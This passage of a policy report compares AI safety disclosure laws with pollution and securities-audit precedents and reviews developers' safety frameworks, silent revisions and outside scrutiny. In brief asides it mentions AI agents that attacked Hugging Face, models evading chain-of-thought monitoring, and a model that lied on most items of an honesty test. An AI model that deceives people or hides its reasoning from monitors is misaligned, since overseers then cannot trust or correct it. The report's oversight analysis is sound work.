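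Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, says the inventory clearly caused companies to improve. Cohen, who co-wrote the 1997 share-price study, cites research in which states with more members of environmental groups had larger reductions, but those states may also have had stricter laws. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* says the inventory is not causing companies to reduce pollution at all. Both positions are too confident. Disclosure probably made some difference, partly by giving governments information they could act on, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

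### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cohen warns against assuming that another disclosure programme will succeed because the inventory did, since nobody fully understands how the inventory worked. The warning applies strongly to AI, because developers' safety test reports contain very different information from inventory reports.

Companies all report their toxic releases in pounds, so a newspaper can print a list of the largest polluters. Corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched their competitors' figures closely to see who was ahead. Pounds are an imperfect measure of harm, since a small release of one chemical can be worse than a large release of another. But a model's danger has no common unit at all, so AI companies that run different tests, as Alder and Rowan did, have no clear ranking to worry about.

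Factory pollution can also be measured outside the factory. De Marchi and Hamilton could question the reports because EPA had monitors that the plants didn't run. The closest equivalent for AI is an external test of the model, which requires access that outsiders often lack. The inventory's history supports external testing in one respect, because the errors in the reports would have been much harder to find without independent measurements.

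Factories also release chemicals year after year, so later measurements can expose a false report. A dangerous model might cause no visible harm for years and then contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A dangerous model would then have about an 86% chance of causing no catastrophe in three years, so three years without one would lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 18%. Smaller incidents can provide more evidence, if companies notice and report them.

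The inventory operated alongside laws that limited other pollutants, and Bui's results suggest that those laws caused much of the fall in releases. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no comparable limits on how dangerous a model may be. If legislators copied only the inventory's disclosure requirement, they might leave out what made releases fall.

The AI rules have some advantages over the inventory. The inventory required polluters only to report their releases accurately, but a large AI developer must also follow its own published framework. A transparency report must also be available when the developer deploys the model. Cohen notes that EPA took up to 18 months to release the inventory's data. And there are only a few large frontier developers, so a regulator with enough staff and authority could examine every report closely, which would be impossible with more than 20,000 factories.

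| Feature | Toxics Release Inventory | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Pounds of each listed chemical, on a standard form | Summaries of risk assessments the developer designed | A detailed account of the developer's evaluations, with random samples |
| Timing | Yearly, about past releases | When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model | Usually by the time the model goes on the EU market |
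| Comparison between companies | Anyone can use one public database | Readers must compare separate documents with no common measure | Mostly left to the AI Office, which receives the full reports |
| Independent evidence | Government air monitors for some chemicals | No external test required | Independent evaluators, unless an exception applies |
| Duty to reduce the danger | None in the inventory, but other pollution laws apply | The developer must follow its own framework | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |

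Some of the inventory's benefits may have come from what companies learned about their own pollution. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* notes that the law made them gather figures on pollutants they had never tracked or added up, which seems to have motivated some of them to act. Leading AI developers already test their models, so a duty to publish will probably surprise their managers less. It could still matter for a developer that has done little testing and has to describe its approach publicly for the first time.

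AI developers' concerns about confidentiality also have a precedent. A company official told Cohen that he had tried to reconstruct his own company's production process from public information on emissions and permits, and had come within a few percentage points.

A standard form would make AI disclosure more like the inventory, because readers could compare developers' tests item by item. Someone would still need to check that the entries were true. Cohen suggested that environmental disclosure might eventually follow the model of company financial statements, which in the United States have a standard format and independent auditors.

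## Why securities law added independent audits to disclosure

The Securities Act of 1933 required American companies selling new shares or bonds to the public to disclose their finances and have an independent accountant certify the figures. Supporters of AI auditing often treat this system as a model. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), for example, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check the books of large corporations. The comparison is useful only if audits improved on disclosure alone and AI safety claims are similar enough to company accounts for an auditor to check them.

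### Fraud and unaudited accounts before 1933

Companies issued about $50 billion of new stocks and bonds in the United States between 1919 and 1931. According to the Department of Commerce's *A Study of the Economic and Legal Aspects* (1933), a considerable part of that money went into securities worth little or nothing. Many of the buyers had first invested during the First World War, when they bought government Liberty bonds. Swindlers then promised them sudden riches if they exchanged the bonds for shares. Banks and bond houses that advertised new securities often added that they believed the issuing company's statements but did not guarantee them.

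Nearly every state regulated the sale of securities, but the laws differed, so a dishonest promoter could move to a state with weaker ones. No general federal law specified what a company had to publish or who should check it. The Department of Commerce study argued for such a law but conceded that estimates of the amount of questionable securities varied considerably.

The collapse of Ivar Kreuger's business empire added to the pressure. Kreuger, a Swedish industrialist known as the "match king", had relied on American investors for new capital until the Wall Street crash of 1929. According to *The Kreuger Crash*, an account by Sweden's central bank, he borrowed 800 million kronor from Swedish commercial banks in 1931 and 1932, equal to 10% of the country's GDP. He died in Paris in March 1932, and his main company, Kreuger & Toll, went bankrupt. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities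 Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) cites research that describes the company as a pyramid scheme that had resisted audits, and credits its failure with helping to pass the securities laws. But members of Congress had been introducing securities bills since 1919, so Kreuger's collapse was not the only cause.

### The Senate hearings and the choice of auditors

The original draft of the Securities Act did not require audited accounts, according to the SEC Historical Society. Fritz (2012), who curated an exhibition on the history of accounting standards, describes drafts that called for an audit only if a company's statements looked doubtful. By the Senate Banking and Currency Committee's hearings in spring 1933, senators were considering a much stronger system, in which government employees would audit companies.

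Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, told the committee that private accountants should do the audits. *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) reprints much of his testimony. Carter said that the country had about 15,000 certified public accountants, and that 85% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits. He argued that accountants who had worked with a company for 20 years would know its business, so they could audit it faster and more cheaply than officials. He doubted that good accountants would leave private practice for government jobs. He also argued that investors would trust the accounts too much if the government checked them.

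Senator Alben Barkley asked whether a company's controller, the employee in charge of its accounts, was much the same as an auditor. Carter answered that the controller was "not independent" because he took orders from his superiors. Carter replied "Our conscience" when Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

Carter had an obvious interest in the outcome, since his profession would get the work. He put the average cost of an audit at $500 to $700 a year. In 1934 George May, the senior partner of Price Waterhouse, told senators that auditing Standard Oil of New Jersey would cost at least $250,000. The senators did not ask him to explain the difference. Standard Oil was far larger than Carter's average company, but Wiesen also points to the two men's motives. Carter wanted to head off government auditors, while May apparently did not want Congress to require annual audits at all.

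Judging by the record, the committee gave less thought to the value of independent audits than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) claimed in 1958, when it said the committee had considered the question "at length". The chairman hurried Carter along, and senators repeated questions he had already answered. Robert Healy was chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, which was to administer the new law. When asked what an auditing firm would do with a company's books, he said, "I do not know what they do." Wiesen concludes that the committee knew little about auditing and had little interest in it.

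The hearings are therefore poor evidence that Congress compared disclosure with and without audits and found unaudited disclosure inadequate. Audits were probably easy to require because most large companies already bought them. Disclosure had the same advantage in AI law, since large developers already published their own safety tests.

### What the securities acts required

Schedule A of the 1933 act listed what a company had to file before it sold securities, including financial statements certified by an independent accountant. Many state laws had officials decide whether securities were a good investment, but the 1933 act did not. SB 53 likewise does not limit how dangerous a model can be.

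The act also made accountants legally responsible to investors. Before then, a merely careless accountant was generally responsible only to the client. This had begun to change when a creditor, Ultramares, sued the accounting firm Touche, Niven, which had failed to uncover overstated accounts receivable (money that customers supposedly owed the client). As Bourveau and colleagues explain, the case established that outsiders could sue for gross negligence as well as fraud.

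Section 11 of the 1933 act also let investors sue accountants over a material error or misleading omission in the certified figures. Accountants could defend themselves by showing that they had made a reasonable investigation. From 1934 a company's directors could rely on the certified figures if they had no reasonable ground to think them untrue. This put much of the responsibility for catching a false figure on the accountants.

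The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and extended the disclosure rules to the annual reports of companies listed on stock exchanges. It let the SEC require audits of those reports, and the SEC did so within months. Companies whose shares traded over the counter, outside the exchanges, did not need an audit.

Auditors also changed what they promised in these years. Carter told the Senate that nobody could swear that a large company's balance sheet was correct, because many of its figures were matters of judgement. A factory's value, for example, depends on how quickly its owner assumes it will wear out. Bourveau and colleagues found that auditors' statements became about 50% longer around this time, but that auditors shifted from vouching for a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles, which a failing company's accounts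 can do.

A financial audit is therefore closer to a compliance audit of Alder than to an external test of its model. It still involves verification, because the auditor decides which records to examine.

### Whether companies needed a mandate

Companies can have good commercial reasons to pay for an audit. Suppose a company borrows $1 million at 6% interest, and lenders would accept 5.9% if an independent accountant had checked its books. The audit would reduce the company's interest by $1,000 a year, which is more than Carter's average fee.

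Bourveau and colleagues searched the annual reports of 1,528 public companies for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30% of companies had an audit in 1900, but about 80% did by 1933. This fits Carter's figure of 85% for the New York Stock Exchange. The researchers say it is also consistent with the economist George Benston's 1969 study, which covered 333 companies on that exchange in 1926 and 508 in 1934. Some of the late growth was not entirely voluntary, because the exchange had been asking newly listed companies to commit to annual audits since April 1932.

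The share of companies with audits was about 16 percentage points higher after 1934 than its earlier average, but most of that increase continued a decades-old trend. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that the mandate added about 3 to 8 points when they allow for the trend or compare companies under the mandate with companies outside it.

They then tested whether mandatory audits were worth anything to investors. They compared voluntary adopters, which had audits before the mandate, with mandatory adopters, which got them only because of it. To separate the mandate's effect on share prices from the Depression's, they used a "difference-in-differences" test, which subtracts the change in voluntary adopters' market value from the change in mandatory adopters' market value. For example, if mandatory adopters rose by 12% and voluntary adopters by 10%, the estimated effect of the mandate would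 be 2 percentage points.

The test showed no significant effect on market value or on liquidity, meaning how easily investors could trade the shares. The companies required to adopt audits showed weak signs of better liquidity than companies that never adopted them.

The mandate may have had little value. It could also have raised trust in every listed company at once, which a comparison of the two groups would not detect. Bourveau and colleagues think this less likely, partly because shares in the over-the-counter market, which the mandate did not cover, followed similar trends. The mandate also forced only a small part of the market to change, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

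Binz and Graham studied the effects of the whole 1934 act and found a more favourable result. After it passed, companies' earnings became more informative to investors, especially for companies that had previously withheld information and those subject to stronger enforcement. The two studies are compatible because the 1934 act also introduced compulsory disclosure and a new regulator, either of which could have helped even if the audit requirement did little.

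Bourveau and colleagues argue that a mandate may also destroy some information, because an audit no longer sets a company apart once every company must have one. They also cite studies of private companies, mainly in Europe and Canada, that cast doubt on the need for compulsory audits, including a 2011 study by Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman.

This evidence is of limited use for AI, because the public cannot spread its risk as investors can. An investor who owns shares in 20 companies loses about 5% of the portfolio if one turns out to be worthless. A single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe even if every other developer is careful.

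Suppose eight of ten developers pay for external testing. Each of the eight has a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model, and each of the two that refuse has a 5% chance. The expected number of dangerous releases is 0.08 from the eight and 0.10 from the other two, so more than half of the danger comes from the two that refused. A mandate that raised the share tested from 80% to 100% could then be very valuable, even though a similar increase in audits did little for the average investor in 1934. The percentages are invented, and the result depends on the developers that refuse being more dangerous than the rest. In the 1930s, the companies that never adopted audits were not obviously riskier than the others, since they were larger and more profitable.

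### McKesson & Robbins and the unchecked warehouses

In 1938 the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, were found to contain $19 million of fictitious assets. *Scandal and reform*, a history of accounting frauds, recounts that the company's auditors had failed to notice. The man who controlled the company was living under a false name and had stolen about $3 million from it, according to Financial History (2025).

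Part of the problem was that auditors could accept a company's paperwork as proof that its goods existed. Wiesen reports that the SEC found auditors often inspected a client's stock in person and wrote directly to its customers to confirm what they owed. The profession recommended these two checks but did not require them. Within months, a committee of the American Institute of Accountants proposed significant changes to how companies appointed auditors and how auditors carried out tests, and the two checks became a normal part of an audit.

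This is a warning about AI audits that consist only of reading documents. An auditor who confirms that Alder's report matches its internal records but never queries the model is like an accountant who reads a stock list without visiting the warehouse. The records may be consistent and still be wrong. An auditor who reran even a small random sample of the tests would be much harder to fool.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

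For decades after the securities acts, the accounting profession largely supervised itself. The SEC had authority over audits but rarely saw how accountants carried them out. In a 1939 speech that Wiesen quotes, the SEC's chief accountant, William Werntz, complained that cases reached the agency after "the horse had been spirited from the barn".

Auditors had a reason to be careful, because a firm with a bad reputation could lose all its clients. That risk did not stop Arthur Andersen, one of the largest firms, from approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed an enormous accounting fraud. Andersen collapsed as a result.

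Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It ended the profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of firms that audit public companies and can punish them. This answered Barkley's question from 69 years earlier about who audits the auditors. Other countries also tightened their rules. *Scandal and reform* notes that Australia required audit partners to rotate after five years and made auditors wait two years before becoming directors or officers of a former client.

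Audits still miss some frauds. Bourveau and colleagues cite the German payments company Wirecard, whose auditor, Ernst & Young, did not detect that the company had overstated its cash. Such scandals do not show that audits are useless, because nobody can count the frauds that audits deterred. But lawmakers and the auditing profession made their main reforms only after a large fraud exposed a weakness. In AI, the first clear evidence that an auditor missed something could be a catastrophe.

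### Agreed standards

Financial audits are easier to justify if there are agreed accounting standards, a trained profession to apply them, and investors who can sue when false accounts lose them money. Standards were the weakest of these in 1933. The New York Stock Exchange and the accountants' institute had begun to develop common principles, and the Federal Reserve had published guidance on verifying financial statements. But Fritz calls authoritative accounting principles at the time "embryonic", and Healy, by then an SEC commissioner, recalled in 1937 that even a definition of the word "audit" had been difficult to find.

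Congress required independent audits before accounting standards were mature. It gave the SEC power to set accounting rules, and the SEC left most of that work to the accounting profession. This history weakens the argument that lawmakers must wait for mature standards before they require AI audits.

Even so, accountants in 1933 had a firmer starting point than AI auditors have now. They measured everything in dollars, and they could check many entries against something outside the company's books, such as a bank balance or a customer's reply. For AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework in 2023. The Transparency Coalition calls it the only generally recognised one, but this leaves out the EU's code of practice, which is much more specific about evaluations. Neither framework specifies how well a model must do on a virology test before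 it counts as dangerous, so two competent testers could agree on every number in Alder's report and still reach completely different conclusions.

### A trained profession

An accounting profession existed in 1933, but its quality was uneven. It had Carter's 15,000 certified accountants and an established textbook, by Robert Montgomery, in its fourth edition. Some states licensed accountants much more carefully than others, and two national associations competed to represent them. Witnesses told Congress that the large firms were generally more reliable, and the ten largest carried out 68% of the audits that Bourveau and colleagues found.

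AI auditing has no profession comparable to accounting. California, Illinois and Virginia only began to create a legal basis for AI audits in 2026. A small profession might be enough at first, because there are few large frontier developers to audit.

But because there are so few developers, an AI auditor would depend heavily on each client. An accounting firm with 100 equally valuable clients loses 1% of its income if it offends one of them, while an AI auditor with five such clients loses 20%. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies tended to choose auditors with many clients and little dependence on any one of them, as one would expect if they wanted auditors whom investors would trust. A firm that specialises in frontier AI cannot have many clients, however good its work is, so it will find it harder to resist pressure. One solution would be for a public body to choose and pay the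 auditors. In 1933, the Senate considered a similar proposal for government auditors, paid for out of companies' registration fees.

### Investors who lose money and can sue

Many investors had lost money by 1933, but they had little power to sue a careless auditor. The Securities Act gave them that power at the same time as it required the audits. Congress could do this fairly easily because the harm was financial. The buyer of a bad bond knows what it cost and what it is now worth, and a court can order the auditor to pay the difference.

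The same investors also created commercial demand for audits, because they could refuse to buy shares in a company whose accounts nobody had checked. But the people most at risk from an AI catastrophe may have no dealings with the developer. If Alder's model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will be neither its customers nor its shareholders, so they cannot demand a lower price in return for the risk. Alder therefore has less reason to pay for an external test voluntarily than a company in the 1920s had to pay for an audit.

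The right to sue after harm occurs would also work less well for AI than for securities. Shareholders may be able to sue an AI developer if its false safety claims lead to a fall in the share price, but that suit would not compensate injured members of the public. A law could let victims sue a negligent AI auditor, just as the 1933 act let investors sue negligent auditors. But a small auditing firm could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, and once the possible damages exceed everything the firm owns, raising them further gives it no more reason to be careful.

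## What developers have published, and how well it can be checked

By the end of 2025, twelve AI developers had published frontier AI frameworks, and the leading ones also published a system card with each major model. Researchers have since scored these documents and compared successive versions. A duty to publish helps readers only if the documents make claims specific enough to be proven wrong and readers notice when a company changes them.

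### What the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They worked at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company so that staff follow the rules. A score of 0% means the framework never mentions the matter, and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so companies can dispute specific judgments.

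Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop.

A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already written. Suppose one company scores 60% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 20% and 50%. Each averages 35%, but a company that copied the better text on each criterion would score 55%. Stelling and colleagues did this calculation for all 65 criteria and got 54%, so the median company could triple its score by copying other companies' text.

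The frameworks were especially weak at defining the most risk a company would accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger not already on its list. Most companies addressed the risk of losing control of a model with research they hoped to do rather than with safeguards.

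None of the twelve companies scored above 25% on promising to let third parties vet or contribute to their test methods, and all scored 0% on promising that outside evaluators could write their reports independently and without suppression. The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

These scores measure what a company promises in its framework, not whether the promise is wise or the company keeps it. Alder could score well for having a clear threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but later released Grok 4 without a model card.

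Rankings also depend on what the assessors read. Stelling and colleagues read only frameworks and put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more kinds of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

### What the test reports disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover many subjects besides safety, including training data and energy use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

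The fall probably exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and added companies it had not scored before, including xAI and Midjourney. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not prepare a report for the 2025 index, so its researchers gathered the information themselves. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

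Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed which capabilities and risks they had evaluated, but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties test their models before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. If Alder 4 had trained on the prompts in a refusal test, it might refuse all of them and still answer reworded versions.

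As with STREAM, a complete report can still describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, warns that developers may present a high score for completeness as evidence of quality.

A more recent review covered one safety measure, chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI has said that such monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had it been running. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) chose five things that developers should report about the monitoring, such as how often harmful behaviour escapes it, and examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026.

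None of the three companies reported all five, but at least one company had reported each, so reporting them all seems feasible. Most of the results came from the companies' private tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat. The results were also hard to compare because the companies had no standard method.

Developers' own use of their models is even harder to assess from public documents. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about it. They propose 15 questions, including how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have volunteered a few details. For example, OpenAI has said that its researchers used its Codex tool to monitor and debug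 a training run, but this does not show how closely anyone supervised the tool.

### Claims a reader can and cannot check

Anthropic has two frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it introduced shortly before SB 53 took effect. In the July 2026 version of the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog explaining the reasons for any material update within 30 days of making it. A reader can check this by looking for the changelog and comparing its date with the update's.

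The same framework states, "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness." This may be true, but the sentence does not identify the reviewers, give their findings or specify how often "regularly" is. A reader would need Anthropic's internal records or a statement from the reviewers to confirm it.

Readers can only partly check even the changelog. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the document from its website. Readers could see the changes Anthropic listed, but could not compare the texts to see whether the list was complete.

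System cards also contain claims that readers cannot verify without the model's raw reasoning and the developer's tests. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind acknowledged that monitoring had become harder, but described the model's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

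OpenAI's statement is easier to believe because the company had little reason to invent a problem with its own product, though it could have understated the problem. Google DeepMind's reassurance needs more support. Davies and Bearman suggest using a standard scale to rate how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning, and giving qualified outsiders access to the raw text so that they, though not the general public, could repeat the rating.

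### Silent changes to the frameworks

A clear promise is less useful if the company can weaken it without readers noticing. Zhu gathered all the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks except three that could not be retrieved, along with each developer's own account of its changes. Seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which yielded 710 records of individual commitments.

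Zhu counts a change as material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" is material because it weakens the obligation.

Suppose Alder raises its virology threshold from 50% to 60%. If Alder writes in its changelog that it raised the threshold, the change is announced. If it writes only that it "updated its biological thresholds", the change is partially announced, because readers learn the subject but not the direction. If it leaves biological thresholds out of the changelog, the change is silent.

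The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient version does not:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the developer. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 were partially announced and 118 were not announced at all. The strict rate, which includes the partially announced changes, is 252 ÷ 392, or 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

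In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models more deeply. The 2025 version contains only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

Google DeepMind only partly announced the changes in one update to its framework. It said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the update made it much harder to tell whether a model had reached one of the danger levels. The previous version defined that level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and the new version replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates".

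Zhu found 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are also counted. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became stronger overall, because dropping one promise to pause development could matter more than adding ten minor commitments.

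Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers mentioned the subject almost as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the direction clear when they had weakened a commitment. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe new measures.

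Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision, including a full explanation of why it had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. But on the strict measure, 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were still silent. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

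A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, works better than a written summary. Only Anthropic published redlines, for five other revisions. Zhu examined one of these revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries missed or only partly described two. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, because the justification that SB 53 requires can explain why a framework changed without listing everything that changed.

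Readers can also miss a change when a developer keeps the same version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a different file, also called version 1.1. The original file applied to models that would match or exceed the best existing ones, but Meta deleted the words "match or" from the replacement.

Zhu's exact percentages should be read with caution. Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the later reliability checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies studied.

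Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 items. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, the two models' agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced.

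The lenient rate is especially uncertain, because it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu reviewed the disputed items, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. But the strict rate was 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments. The study has no comparison with other industries, so it cannot show whether AI developers are unusually bad at explaining their revisions. The individual examples are more reliable than the rates, because Zhu published the wording of both versions.

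### Whether the documents improved after the duties took effect

Zhu's figures for the eight revisions with an account show no clear fall in the silent revision rate after January 2026. The rate should have fallen if SB 53 had made developers explain their revisions better.

| Revision | Date of the new version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
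| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

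The combined strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. But only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and their rates moved in opposite directions. The 67% figure also omits four Anthropic revisions with redlines. Including them would lower it, though perhaps not by much, since the one Zhu examined contained only five material changes.

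The law, which requires at least one review a year, may have led Microsoft to weaken a voluntary promise. The company used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, citing "regulatory obligations".

xAI's revision of June 2026 raises a question about compliance. By Zhu's definition, it contained 44 material changes, including the replacement of a numerical limit on a model's dishonesty in testing with a general description of acceptable risk. Zhu found no published account of the revision. SB 53 requires a justification for material modifications but does not define them, so this does not establish that xAI broke the law.

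The other scores cannot show what the laws achieved. The 2025 transparency index came out before SB 53 took effect. Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher on the index, but mostly on topics such as usage policies, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Stelling and colleagues scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

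A better test would apply the same 65 criteria to each framework before and after January 2026, and compare developers that SB 53 covers with those it does not. The law might not improve frameworks much even if every company obeyed it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law's text only "partial" on transparency, and a developer could comply with the law using a framework as vague as the ones that scored badly in 2025.

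## Whether publication brings in outside experts as informal auditors

Anyone can check a published framework or system card. Some researchers, journalists and campaign groups do so as informal auditors, with no appointment or privileged access. If enough capable people found problems this way and developers fixed them, publication could bring some of the benefits of an audit without a law requiring one.

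### Who checks the documents

Some informal auditors are academics or work at think tanks. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, traced the changes between versions of developers' frameworks. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman compared companies' disclosures about monitoring. Studies like these describe their methods, so others can challenge them, but they take time. The first version of the monitoring study circulated in July 2026 but covered system cards published only up to May.

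Watchdogs can react faster. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a website, Watchtower, that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. With another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, it also compiled "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's leadership and governance. Journalists bring such work to a wider audience, as Fortune (2025) did with the OpenAI collection.

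Independent commentators also read the documents closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. METR, the non-profit evaluator, reviews such reports too, but usually by agreement with the developer and with access to unpublished material. It is not an informal auditor in those cases, but its reviews can show what other readers miss.

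This work has no regular source of funding. Davies had a fellowship, and nonprofits such as the Midas Project generally depend on donations and grants. None of this funding obliges anyone to read a particular document. Alder's report might get no expert readers if a more famous company published one in the same week.

There is no register of informal auditors, but the same names recur. When the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another independent writer, both rejected OpenAI's defence. Adler also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did staff from METR and from SaferAI, the group that scored the twelve frameworks. These few people have a lot to read. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the August report as 186 pages long, nearly all of it new, and apologises in advance for any errors of interpretation.

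### Three kinds of error

What informal auditors can find depends on the evidence an error leaves in public. Alder could make three kinds:

- **Errors visible in the text.** Alder promises to hold back any model that scores 50% or more on its virology test, then reports a score of 55% for a model it is releasing. Missing tests and weakened commitments also belong here.
- **Errors that need access to the model.** By testing without web search, Alder underestimates what its model can do.
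- **Errors that need internal records.** Alder runs its test thirty times and reports only the ten lowest scores.

More readers help catch only errors that are visible in the text. Suppose five people read Alder's report, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that the 55% score breaks its promise. If they read independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But if the report leaves no trace of the twenty missing runs, each reader's chance of finding them is zero, however many people read it.

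### Errors visible in the text

xAI made it unusually easy for readers to check one of its promises. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, according to Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's cases. xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

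The contradiction did not keep the model off the market. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just within the limit. The limit may have led xAI to make that model more honest, but the score alone is not enough to show this. In June 2026 xAI removed the numerical limit, which made criticism harder because readers can no longer catch the company breaking it.

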